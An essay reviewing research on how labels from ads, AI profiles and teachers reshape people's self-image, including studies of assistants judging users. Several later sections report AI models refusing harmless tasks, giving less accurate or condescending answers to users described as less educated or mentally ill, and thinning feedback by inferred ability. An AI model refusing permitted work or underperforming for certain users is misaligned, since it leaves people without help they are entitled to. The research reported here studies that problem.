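In the first study described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students spent ten minutes online, planning a trip and browsing. They all then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say the advert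 suggested that they had sophisticated food preferences, and more likely to want a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students who thought the advert was based on their age and gender were no keener on the coupon than those who got no explanation.

A 20-year-old woman learns nothing about herself from an advert aimed at all 20-year-old women, but an advert based on her browsing seems to describe her in particular.

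But the coupon result has a simpler explanation. A student who believes that an algorithm has analysed her browsing may expect it to predict which restaurants she would enjoy, without thinking any differently about herself. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes two other studies that make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In one, people who believed that their browsing had led to an advert for a luxury watch rated themselves as more sophisticated than people who saw it as an ordinary advert. In the other, people who thought their behaviour had led to an advert for an environmentally friendly speaker rated themselves as greener. They were also more willing to support an environmental charity, which trust in the algorithm's product recommendations can't easily explain.

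It is less clear that anyone gave the charity money. The university reports that participants were more likely to donate, but the researchers' article in The Conversation, *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, says that they were more interested in donating. Participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers expected, because they rated how green they were just after reading that their browsing had led to an advert for a green product.

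In the fourth study, the researchers presented hot chocolate as either an indoor or an outdoor drink. The outdoor version had no effect on people who didn't care for outdoor activities, but Oetting quotes the paper's further finding that an advert accurately targeted at such people could make them feel even less outdoorsy. The adverts seem to have pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. If an assistant's labels work the same way, they could widen a small initial difference between an anxious user and a confident one.

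All of this depends on people knowing that their behaviour led to the advert. Advertisers mark such adverts with a small blue triangle, but Oetting cites a 2013 survey in which only 6 percent of people recognised it, though awareness was 37 percent in a later survey. An assistant can make the connection much clearer. If it begins a reply with "since you tend to worry about your supervisor's reaction", the student learns what it has inferred and that the inference came from her messages.

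### Near misses and wild errors

The label's effect depended on whether participants could find something in their own past that fitted it. The researchers say the targeting must be at least moderately accurate for the label to have an effect, but nobody's browsing had actually determined which adverts they saw.

Someone who learns that a machine has drawn a conclusion from her behaviour will probably try to remember what she did to prompt it. If she hikes now and then, an advert for hiking boots reminds her of those hikes, and "outdoorsy" seems a fair description. If she has never hiked, the best explanation is that the machine made a mistake. The article in The Conversation adds that shared computers and searches on other people's behalf make adverts less accurate. Assistants have the same problem, and a user who has been asking about her brother's drinking will easily dismiss advice about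 her own.

Rejecting absurd labels does little to protect people from labels that are nearly right. A label is most likely to change the doctoral student if it is partly true of her and she is unsure about it. "You're a perfectionist" would fit almost anyone who has spent months editing a thesis. An assistant that has read the student's messages from those months can also support the label with examples, which an advert can't.

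The experiment by Bauer and Gill, in which people moved towards badly wrong scores, does not necessarily contradict this. People can check "outdoorsy" against their memories, but they may have little to compare an algorithm's score with, so they can believe a score even when it is badly wrong.

People also sometimes try to make a wrong label fit. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) describes two interview-based studies in which people looked at the interests that advertising systems had inferred about them, some of which were wrong. In one, by Eslami and colleagues (2018), many participants looked for reasons why the algorithm might be right instead of concluding that it had made a mistake. In the other, people often assumed that an inference reflected something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it.

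Petro's own experiment tested unflattering adverts, of the kind that sell weight-loss products or wrinkle cream. It divided 120 people into five groups. Four groups saw adverts that were either favourable or unfavourable, and either personalised or not, while the fifth saw none. The results gave some support to the idea that an unfavourable personalised advert can temporarily change how people see themselves, even if it doesn't refer to anything specific they have done. Petro expected people with low self-esteem to be more affected, but found no evidence of this. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed such a difference. Together with Kraut's weak result for "uncharitable", the experiment suggests that insults can change how people see themselves, but less reliably than compliments do.

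### Machines that read moods and personalities

Feelings are harder to check than whether one likes hiking, because the same racing heart can seem like excitement or dread. Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, used a sensor that measures the skin's electrical activity, which rises with many kinds of arousal. They described the readings to some people as a sign of stress and to others more positively. People's reports of their emotions matched the description they were given, and some trusted the system over their own judgement. An assistant that tells a student she sounds anxious, when she is only keyed up before a deadline, could change how she interprets those sensations.

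Personality descriptions have a different weakness. People accept vague statements that fit almost everyone as descriptions of themselves in particular, which is called the *Barnum effect* after the showman P. T. Barnum. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in the 1940s by giving each of his students a personality sketch supposedly based on a test they had taken. The students rated the sketches as highly accurate, although they had all received the same text. A vague label easily meets the condition that Summers and colleagues found, since everyone can remember something that fits it.

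In an MIT master's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee (2024) looked for the effect in predictions attributed to AI. The 238 participants filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality and played an investment game. They then read invented predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones. Those who got favourable predictions found them more valid, reliable, useful and personal. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe those attributed to AI, and people with a more reflective style of thinking were not significantly more sceptical.

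Lee measured whether people believed the predictions, and only proposed an experiment on whether such predictions change behavior. But the results suggest that users may be poor judges of whether an assistant has understood them. If a provider asks users to rate their profiles and keeps the ones they like, it may end up with profiles that are flattering but no more accurate than those it discarded.

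### What happens when people can see the evidence

A horoscope gives no reasons that its reader could check, but an AI profile can. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, built a system that describes how a person communicates at work, so that an AI agent can write messages in their style. It works in two steps:

1. A language model reads the person's meeting transcripts and group chats, looking for one trait at a time, such as talkativeness. For each trait it picks out two to five examples.
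2. The model uses these examples to rate the person from 1 to 5 on each statement in a standard questionnaire, such as "I always have a lot to say", and gives its reasons.

Twenty people from one organisation rated themselves on the same statements the AI used to rate them. They then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with the excerpts and reasons behind each AI rating and large disagreements marked in red. In 99 of 411 judgements, or about 24 percent, they settled on a rating between their own and the AI's.

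The excerpts helped some participants spot where the AI had mischaracterised them, and helped some revise their opinion of themselves. Participants also discussed which version of themselves they wanted an agent to present, since a person may be blunt with colleagues and diplomatic with managers. A rating between the two might therefore mean that someone had learned something about themselves or had chosen how to appear.

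The system predictably rated people too highly on socially desirable traits and rated a trait as absent when it found no examples of it, so someone who is funny only at home could be rated humourless. Nobody reconsidered their ratings without seeing the AI's, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of considering the same statements twice. People also often choose a middle value when they disagree with someone, whether or not the other person is right.

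### Error, flattery or self-knowledge

Whether it is good or bad to move towards a machine's description depends on what the person has learned from it. In the restaurant study, the students could not have learned anything about themselves from the advert, because everyone saw the same one and the researchers had made up the explanation. Updating their self-image was reasonable given what they had been told, but it was still a mistake, because the explanation each student received was chosen at random.

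Flattery explains part of the shift in self-ratings in other studies. People in Lee's study found invented good news more convincing than invented bad news. If ASPECT's users moved mainly towards higher ratings on desirable traits, the same bias could be responsible. A person who accepts an unwelcome rating after reading what she said in six meetings is more likely to have learned something about herself, because a transcript records interruptions that people don't notice themselves making.

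If a person changes her self-rating after seeing an AI's profile of her, researchers could test whether she has learned something about herself. They could ask colleagues to rate her, or record ten of her meetings before she sees the profile. If her revised rating predicts the colleagues' ratings or her behavior in the meetings better than her original one did, she has probably learned something. The colleagues shouldn't know what the AI concluded. The recordings should predate the profile because she may start behaving like it once she has seen it, and researchers would then mistake that change for insight.

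Some changes fit none of these descriptions. If the "tidy" children believed their teacher on the first day, they were mostly wrong, but by the end of the experiment they were much less wrong. People can benefit from a false belief about themselves if acting on it makes it true and they want the result. Becoming tidy does a child no harm, but a student may lose a great deal if she comes to believe that she can't take criticism.

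### Listening personalities and yearly archetypes

Some products turn this kind of label into entertainment. Examples include Spotify's listening personalities and the archetypes that users receive in yearly summaries of how they used a service. These labels meet most of the conditions under which the experiments found effects. They are usually flattering and vague enough to fit many people, and users know the labels are based on their own behaviour.

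Osler writes about how such labels enter the stories people tell about themselves. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that numbers and neat categories give people a pleasant feeling of having understood something, which encourages them to stop asking questions. For example, someone whom Spotify calls an Early Adopter may not wonder whether she listens to so much new music out of curiosity or because her new boyfriend has a large record collection.

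Recommendations can then reinforce the story. In Osler's example, a user watches pottery videos and TikTok shows her more of them, until a passing interest becomes an important part of who she thinks she is. Osler calls this "narrative railroading". Digital diaries kept through years of depression may also make it harder for someone to start thinking of herself as happy. But records can help too, for example when a mood tracker shows a depressed person that earlier episodes passed within weeks.

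In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) object to accounts that present users as passive. People who ask ChatGPT to describe them argue about the result, edit it and show it to others to see whether it seems accurate. Some of the ChatGPT users Monteiro interviewed wanted wrong inferences corrected, which supports this objection. Yet a person can dispute part of a description and still absorb the rest, and someone who edits "brilliant but disorganised" down to "disorganised" has accepted the machine's choice of topic.

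People may also be more likely to adopt a label as part of how they see themselves if they show it to others. In experiments by Schlenker and colleagues (1994), which Petro reviews, people prepared to present themselves in a certain way in an interview. They changed their view of themselves to match only if they believed the interview would take place. Later studies found similar changes when people presented themselves in a public blog, and larger changes when they got feedback that confirmed the impression, even if they thought a computer had written the feedback. Someone who posts her archetype for her friends and gets replies like "so you!" has both an audience and confirmation. In Petro's own experiment, however, feeling observed did not explain the effect of the adverts.

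### How long the change lasts

Petro distinguishes a stable core self-concept from the *working self-concept*, which is whatever a situation brings to mind about oneself and changes from hour to hour. Her experiment measured only the working self-concept. The advert studies probably did the same, and the researchers' article about them mentions no follow-up. People who felt sophisticated just after seeing an advert for a watch may have lost that feeling within hours.

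The older experiments found longer-lasting effects, of one to two weeks for Kraut's donors and at least two weeks for the tidy children. But they measured donations and litter, so they are only indirect evidence that anyone's self-image changed for that long. Studies also differ in what they mean by "self". *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how people interact with computers, found six ways of framing it. A rating on a five-point scale can change in a minute, but none of these experiments ran long enough to observe a change in the story a person tells about her life, which may take years.

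Repetition may matter more than the strength of any single label. Over eight days, someone who saw the children all day repeatedly told them they were tidy. An archetype assigned once a year is easy to forget, but an assistant that has stored "perfectionist" in its memory can bring it up every time the student opens her thesis.

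## Can a label change someone who never learns of it?

A label can affect a person who doesn't know it exists, provided that somebody else believes it. This differs from adopting a machine's description of oneself, which requires having come across it.

In 1977, the psychologists Mark Snyder, Elizabeth Tanke and Ellen Berscheid used telephone calls to show that a label can change someone who never learns of it. They paired male students with female students they had never met, and each pair talked for ten minutes. Before the call, each man received a photograph that he believed was of his partner. It actually showed a different woman, and the researchers chose at random whether she was attractive or unattractive. The women knew nothing about the photographs.

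Judges who also knew nothing about the photographs listened to recordings of the women's side of the conversations. They rated the women whose partners believed them attractive as friendlier, more likeable and more sociable than the other women. Other judges, who heard only the men, rated those who thought they were talking to an attractive woman as warmer and more outgoing. It seems the men's belief changed how they spoke, and the women responded in kind.

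This experiment shows behavioural confirmation with most other explanations ruled out. The photographs were assigned at random, so the "attractive" women weren't more sociable to begin with. The judges couldn't hear the men or see the pictures, so the difference was in what the women said and how they said it. The women could presumably hear whether a man was warm or cool, but they couldn't know why.

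The effect of another person's expectation may not last beyond one conversation. In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) had each person interact with two partners in turn. The first partner expected the person to be either hostile or not, and the second had heard nothing about them. People behaved with more hostility when the first partner expected it. They stayed more hostile towards the second partner only if they had come to see their earlier behaviour as a sign of their own character.

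If users react to assistants in the same way, a hidden label will mostly affect how a user behaves in that chat. The effect is more likely to last beyond the chat if they explain their behaviour to themselves as "that's just what I'm like".

### Children who were about to bloom

Teachers have months to act on an expectation. In the best-known classroom experiment, reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) gave the children of a Californian primary school an IQ test and told the teachers it was a new way of spotting pupils about to make rapid intellectual progress. They gave the teachers the names of about a fifth of the children, supposedly identified by the test but actually picked at random, and asked them not to tell the children or their parents.

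Eight months later, the 65 "bloomers" had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the other 255 children 8.4, a difference of 3.8 points. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest grades. Seven first-grade bloomers gained 27.4 points, compared with 12.0 for their classmates, and 12 second-grade bloomers gained 16.5, compared with 7.0. In the four older grades, bloomers gained 3.4 points more than their classmates in one grade and about the same as them in the other three.

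This famous result therefore rests largely on 19 young children, and some of the scores are hard to believe. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) lists five bloomers whose IQs supposedly rose from 17 to 110, 18 to 122, 133 to 202, 111 to 208 and 113 to 211. A child with a true IQ of 17 could not sit a written test in an ordinary classroom. Without these five children, the difference between the bloomers and the rest disappears.

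The teachers also gave the final tests themselves, so they may have coached the children they had hopes for. Rosenthal's own attempt to repeat the experiment at two schools in the Midwest, mentioned in a footnote in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, did not reproduce the result. The children on the list had no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the boys on the list gained more than other boys, but the girls on the list gained about 5 points while other girls gained about 15. At the Californian school, it was the girls who had benefited in reasoning.

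*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that only slightly more than a third of the later replications found an effect. Critics took such results as proof that there was no effect. Defenders replied that a third was far more than the roughly one in 20 that chance alone would produce. In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin combined 345 studies from classrooms, laboratories and workplaces and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between what one person expected and what the other then did. This showed that expectations can be self-fulfilling, but it left open whether they can raise a child's IQ.

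### The first two weeks

The replications got different results partly because some teachers never believed the researchers. In one replication, 61 percent of the teachers said afterwards they had not expected the named children to improve. Some said they already knew the children and what they could do.

Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, tested this explanation on 18 experiments. For each, he calculated an effect size *d*, the IQ advantage of the favoured children divided by the standard deviation of the other children's scores. The average was only 0.11. He then grouped the experiments by how long the teachers had known their classes before hearing the false predictions. The last column of the table converts his averages into IQ points, assuming the usual standard deviation of 15.

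| Weeks of contact beforehand | Experiments | Average *d* | IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

The time teachers had already spent with their pupils accounts for more than half the variation in results between the experiments. Coaching also seems a less likely explanation, because among experiments with little earlier contact, those whose testers didn't know which children were on the list still found an effect of 0.21.

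Raudenbush compared different experiments, though, and researchers who reached teachers early also tended to be more persuasive in other ways. In one school, the principal met each teacher individually in the first week to stress how important the IQ results were. Some of the apparent effect of timing may therefore come from how convincingly teachers were misled.

The effect also appeared in older children. It was absent between the third and sixth grades but returned in the seventh, when American pupils often move to a new school whose teachers have heard nothing about them. A false label seems to have the most effect when the person who receives it knows little else about the person it describes.

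An assistant without memory starts every conversation knowing as little about the user as a teacher knows about new pupils on the first day of term. An assistant with memory could in principle ignore a label that doesn't fit, as the experienced teachers did. But it would have to give up wrong guesses, and the pilot by Sun and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. Jussim reports that self-fulfilling prophecies are stronger among dogmatic teachers, who don't correct their expectations when they get new information.

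### What teachers expect when nobody deceives them

Outside experiments, teachers form their own expectations, mostly from pupils' earlier work. To study the effect of these expectations, researchers record them early in the year and compare them with what pupils achieve by the end, adjusting for earlier achievement, family background and sometimes motivation. If two pupils match on these measures but the teacher expects more of one, and that pupil then does better, the expectation may have helped.

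According to Jussim, such studies typically find that when a teacher's expectation is one standard deviation higher, the pupil's later achievement is 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. The true effect may be smaller. In *Chapter 13. Teacher Expectations*, Jussim (2019) collected every such study he knew of and got an average effect of 0.17 when he counted them equally, but 0.07 when he gave larger studies more weight. He suspects that small studies are published mainly when they find large effects.

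Teachers' expectations predict pupils' achievement well, mainly because they are accurate. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and achievement, and self-fulfilling prophecies for the rest. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur, but that their effects are usually small and more likely to fade than to build up. They thought it unclear whether these prophecies do more harm than good overall.

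When Jussim wrote *Chapter 14. Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, four classroom studies had directly examined whether the effects of expectations grow or fade. None found that the effects grew, and all found at least some sign that they shrank. The fading is surprising because low expectations could lead to poor work, which could lead to even lower expectations. Jussim admits that this argument for growth sounds compelling until one hears an equally good argument for fading.

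Some effects may be much larger than these averages. Jussim and Harber acknowledge that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups, and Jussim (2007) lists black pupils, poor pupils and those with a record of low achievement. He also includes pupils with diagnostic labels such as ADHD or "learning disabled", which teachers tend to trust because they sound scientific, even though many of the labels are wrong. Effects also vary between teachers. In *The powerful impact of teacher expectations*, Rubie-Davies and Hattie (2025) review research by Elisha Babad in which teachers who readily believed stereotypes had large negative effects on their pupils. The average effect can therefore be 0.1 even if a few children are seriously harmed.

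Teachers' expectations also influence their own marking. The expectations predict the grades teachers give better than they predict scores on standardised tests, which teachers don't mark. Only about half of the link between expectations and grades exists because the expectations were accurate. The rest comes from a combination of real changes in the pupil and generous or harsh marking. An assistant that estimates a user's level from her messages is in effect giving grades, and nobody routinely checks its estimates against a separate test.

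Labels could have larger effects with assistants than the small ones found in classrooms. Teachers are fairly accurate because they have marked a child's work and seen last year's results, while an assistant may have only a turn of phrase and the time of day to go on. More wrong guesses mean more false labels that could come true. However, a user can stop using the assistant, which could limit the effect.

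### Do assistants treat users differently by type?

Behavioural confirmation needs a difference in treatment, and there is now good evidence that a short description of the user can produce one. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents 176 tasks that require several steps and the use of software tools. Each task has a harmful and a harmless version, and Yildirim ran both with three kinds of prompt:

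- *No biography:* only the task.
- *Neutral biography:* a few sentences in which the user describes working as a project coordinator and enjoying books, films and occasional travel.
- *Disclosure:* the same biography with one more sentence, "I have a mental health condition."

Another model, GPT-4o, scored how well the agent had done each task, without seeing the biography. These are the results for the harmless versions.

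| Model and measure | No biography | Neutral biography | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, score | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, score | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, score | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, refusals | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, refusals | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |

The neutral biography alone caused 6.6 of the 10.4 points that GPT-5.2 lost between the first column and the last, and 8.8 of the 14.9 that Opus lost. Liking films hardly suggests vulnerability, so much of the fall must come from something other than stigma, perhaps from personal details unrelated to the task. The further effect of the disclosure was modest, and it was not reliably statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT-5-mini scored about 75 percent whatever the user said.

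The disclosure may still have mattered. When Yildirim replaced it with one about a physical disability or a chronic illness for three of the models, the pattern did not consistently appear, so the models weren't simply reacting to any mention of health. They may have treated the sentence as a sign of vulnerability and responded more cautiously, or a safety filter may have reacted to the words, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

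Opus seems to have refused more tasks for some users but done the tasks it accepted equally well for everyone. If a refused task scores about zero, its average on accepted tasks was roughly 82 percent in all three conditions. Most models also refused the harmful versions of the tasks more often after the disclosure, which is an advantage in those cases. Because each harmless task is modeled on a malicious one, it may resemble things that models have learned to refuse, so the gap could be smaller for an everyday request like editing a chapter.

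### Less educated users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found differences in the answers themselves in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put short self-descriptions before 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about science and some about common misconceptions, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B.

One test used pairs of user descriptions that differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8 percent of the science questions correctly when the description was of a well-educated Iranian, but 69.3 percent when it was of a less educated one. For American users the figures were 94.1 and 91.7 percent, so low education lowered Claude's accuracy much more when the user was also foreign. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this test, and Llama did better on the questions about misconceptions with the less educated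 Iranian than with no description.

Claude also refused to answer nearly 11 percent of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it knew nothing about the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44 percent of those to less educated users. One user who had described a life of fishing and old cars in a Russian village asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on. Claude gave other users the correct answer, but it declined to answer this user and offered to talk about their hobbies instead.

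The models are from 2024, and the user descriptions are close to caricature. One user, for example, regrets not having had "much schoolin'". Hardly anyone introduces themselves to an assistant like this, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that memory features can supply the same kind of information by carrying personal details from one conversation into the next.

In all of the experiments, the model read the user's type in plain words, which may limit how far the results apply to guesses. A passing impression from someone's spelling probably influences the model less. But once an assistant has saved "beginner" or "seems anxious" in a profile, the next conversation starts with a sentence much like the ones the researchers wrote.

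Models also draw such conclusions without being asked and may keep them even when the user says otherwise. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, every model tested did this with gender. The paper warns that the quality of answers, as well as their content, can vary with such assumptions.

### Feedback on the same essay

Education is the most obvious place where a hidden guess about ability could come true, and American school districts are already trying out AI tools that comment on pupils' writing. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds and asked for comments, each time adding a different sentence about the pupil. They then looked for words that became more or less common when only that sentence changed.

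When the prompt described the pupil as not meeting academic standards, the comments focused more on corrections, with more words like "should", "spelling", "error" and "proofread". When it described the pupil as exceeding them, comments on the same essays focused more on developing the argument, with more words like "consider", "strengthen", "nuanced" and "compelling".

Feedback for pupils described as having a learning disability was warm and undemanding. It used "great" and "let's" more often and recommended shorter, simpler sentences. Feedback for "unmotivated" pupils was enthusiastic, with less of the detailed criticism that "motivated" pupils received. When the prompt described a pupil as still learning English, words typical of language correction rose from 4.9 to about 8.7 percent of the words counted. Comments for pupils described as black contained more praise and more about personal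 experience, and less about evidence and claims.

Human teachers do some of this too. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, overpraised minority pupils and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The classroom studies also suggest why this could harm pupils. Teachers who expect a lot of a pupil are warmer and set higher standards, and Jussim thinks pupils benefit from the combination, not from warmth alone.

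Counting words doesn't show that the comments were worse. Some children with learning disabilities may well need shorter sentences, and someone who makes many spelling mistakes needs to hear about them. But the comparison used the same essays for every pupil. The sentence about the pupil often changed the wording of the comments ten times as much as the pupil's real characteristics or the quality of the essay did. When the researchers supplied only a name that suggested a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The models were older, the newest from 2024.

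### The beginner who wasn't

Suppose that the doctoral student needs some statistics for one chapter. She has used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, but she wants a clean sentence for a footnote. So she asks the assistant what regression is. A loop could then develop like this:

1. The assistant concludes that she is a beginner.
2. It tells her that regression draws the best line through a cloud of dots, and leaves out the conditions under which the line can mislead.
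3. She doesn't learn that her own data, which include several measurements from each person, break one of those conditions.
4. Her next question is about how to draw the line, since the line is all the answer gave her to ask about.
5. The assistant now has two simple questions from her, and "beginner" looks like a good guess.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The experiments on essays and biographies give some support to the first two, since they show that models pitch their answers differently for different types of people, although none of them used the word "beginner". The classroom research, in which pupils learn more when teachers give them harder material and help them with it, gives some support to the third. The fourth step is a plausible guess.

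The student's messages would look the same in either of two cases. She may know less than she would have known after a fuller answer, or she may know as much as before and be following the assistant's lead, as people do in conversation. In the second case the label is still false, and only the evidence for it has changed.

A strong counterargument is that beginners *should* get different answers. In the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students new to a kind of algebra problem learned faster by studying worked solutions than by solving the problems themselves. In 2006, Paul Kirschner, Sweller and Richard Clark argued from several decades of such research that novices generally learn more from full guidance than from finding things out alone. Working memory is limited, so a novice who has to search for a method has little left for understanding it.

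If an assistant correctly labels someone a beginner and gives them more guidance, that guidance should help them improve until the label no longer applies. An assistant that treated everyone as an expert to avoid labelling anybody would give too little help to the people who need it most.

Guidance can backfire when an assistant misjudges how much a user knows. Detailed support that helps novices often stops helping people who know more, and can hold them back, because they have to work through explanations they don't need. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described this "expertise reversal effect" in 2003. An answer written for a beginner may therefore slow down a doctoral student.

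A guided answer also differs from a thin one. A worked example shows and explains every step, including the difficult ones, whereas the reply about the cloud of dots is easy to read because it omits the difficult part. The research on novices supports explaining more to beginners, not telling them less. The comments on the "low-achieving" pupils' essays were often brief and corrective, so they look more like thin answers.

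Unlike a schoolchild, the student can end the loop with a single sentence, such as "I know the basics, what are the assumptions?" But to write it, she has to suspect that the assistant left something out. A real beginner is less likely to suspect this, and so is anyone who has had simple answers for so long that they seem complete.

### The missing measurement

The experiments on people measured how one person's belief affected another's behaviour, even if only for ten minutes, but the experiments on AI measured only the model's replies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that measuring the effects on actual users was beyond the scope of their work, and Yildirim says that the needs left unmet after unnecessary refusals have yet to be quantified. No pupil in the *Marked Pedagogies* study read the comments or revised an essay in response.

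Nobody has yet compared real users whose assistant privately assumes they are beginners with similar users whose assistant doesn't, to see what each group knows and asks a month later. The five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues came closest, but it did not include inferred traits. The classroom research is the best available guide to the size of the effect. It suggests that the effect would typically be small, but larger for people who already face low expectations elsewhere.

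## How do people react when an assistant treats them as fragile or dangerous?

Users may never notice an assistant's private guess about them, but they will probably notice a refusal or an unexpected hotline number, and they can describe how it felt. The fullest accounts come from Tang and colleagues' study of refusals. They defined a refusal as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user expected, whether the assistant declines openly or changes the subject. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

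Only 13 of the 32 users had met such a refusal themselves. Participants rated scenarios that the researchers took from news stories and Reddit, on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Professionals gave the refusals an average of 4.07, and users gave them 3.64. The two groups' combined average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, so they expected a refusal to hurt somewhat at first and to do little harm or good later.

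These numbers are weak evidence. The gap between professionals and users is only about a quarter of the standard deviation within either group, so it could easily be chance. Most of the scenarios also involved refusals that went badly, because people seldom post about ones that went well.

The interviews are more informative. The man who felt "infantilized" when he mentioned alcohol and ageing also felt watched. He no longer knew what the system would do with what he told it, because it didn't seem to be on his side. He thought the safeguards were there to stop people who try to trick the model, when most users are trying to get help.

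Another user relied on ChatGPT for spiritual guidance. When she was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, it told her that it couldn't break curses for her. In such conversations it also offered to talk about fiction instead, which she found insulting. A user who wanted help during an online conflict felt "kind of betrayed", even though they knew it was "just the machine with safety protocols".

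One woman, who has a disability and saves her limited energy for the people she can see, began confiding in ChatGPT after a parent died. She felt ashamed the first time it told her it couldn't talk about something. But she came to prefer open refusals to gentle changes of subject, because an open refusal made it clear that something she had said had triggered the system. When ChatGPT changed the subject gently, it mixed stock phrases into paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation, and she had to work out what was going on. She acknowledged that newcomers might find the gentle approach easier to take.

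Hiding a label from a user may not prevent harm, because a user who notices a change of subject still looks for the reason. "I can't talk about that" could mean that the assistant thinks she is too delicate for the topic or that she has bad intentions. People tend to complain of condescension when they think the assistant sees them as fragile, and of accusation when they think it sees them as dangerous.

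### Other accounts of rejection

*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems. One participant asked an assistant for ways to reduce anxiety. The assistant refused without properly explaining why, and the participant's anxiety got worse. Some participants took a break from AI after an assistant denied their requests or discouraged them.

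Another participant reported hearing noises at home. The assistant suggested that the noises might be related to the person's past schizophrenia, and the person began to distrust their own senses, although a doctor had diagnosed only a mild condition. This is a rare report of a real user who saw themselves differently after an assistant labeled them. It is a single recollection, and the researchers recruited only people who had already had a bad experience with AI, so the survey can't show how often this happens.

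*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) quotes users who called sudden refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper argues that a refusal meant to prevent physical harm can cause psychological harm, which may then raise the physical risk. That is plausible for someone who is isolated and has just confided in a chatbot, but the quotations show only the psychological harm.

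Some users come to accept the reason for a refusal, but not all of them feel helped by it. The user who decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help said that when it shuts him down now, he realises he was getting too worked up and starts to feel better. The user who felt betrayed also came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

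### The protests over Claude and ChatGPT

In 2025, users of Claude complained online that in long conversations it had started to suggest they might have a mental health problem. Anthropic's published instructions that August told Claude to share its concerns openly if it noticed signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of contact with reality. A user who hears such a concern knows what to dispute, but disputing it is unusually hard because a person in a manic episode may also insist that they have never felt better.

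ChatGPT users protested in September, when OpenAI began routing emotional messages to another model. Many of them had chosen GPT-4o, an older model they found warmer, and they objected to being switched without clear notice. The switch could act as an implied label, because users who got a cooler reply right after sending a sad message could easily guess the reason.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users after an outcry, and retired it again in February 2026. The withdrawal affected everyone who used the model, whatever the company had inferred about them, so the grief and anger that followed are evidence of attachment, not of how people react to a label. That attachment helps explain the fury over routing, because someone who thinks of a particular model as a friend loses that friend when she is upset and gets switched to another model.

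### Hiding, rewording and leaving

A user who dislikes how an assistant treats her can change what she shows it. The best experimental evidence that people do this comes from a study of music listeners. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the study. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. After a warm-up session, they gave each person one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns what people like.

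Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly looked at "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told it mainly looked at listening time. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently from people who didn't, on almost every measure. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain that difference, since both groups were in the same study. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adjusted their behavior in similar ways in daily life. Some browsed in private mode, kept several accounts for different moods, or ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Some didn't want the algorithm to "pigeonhole" them.

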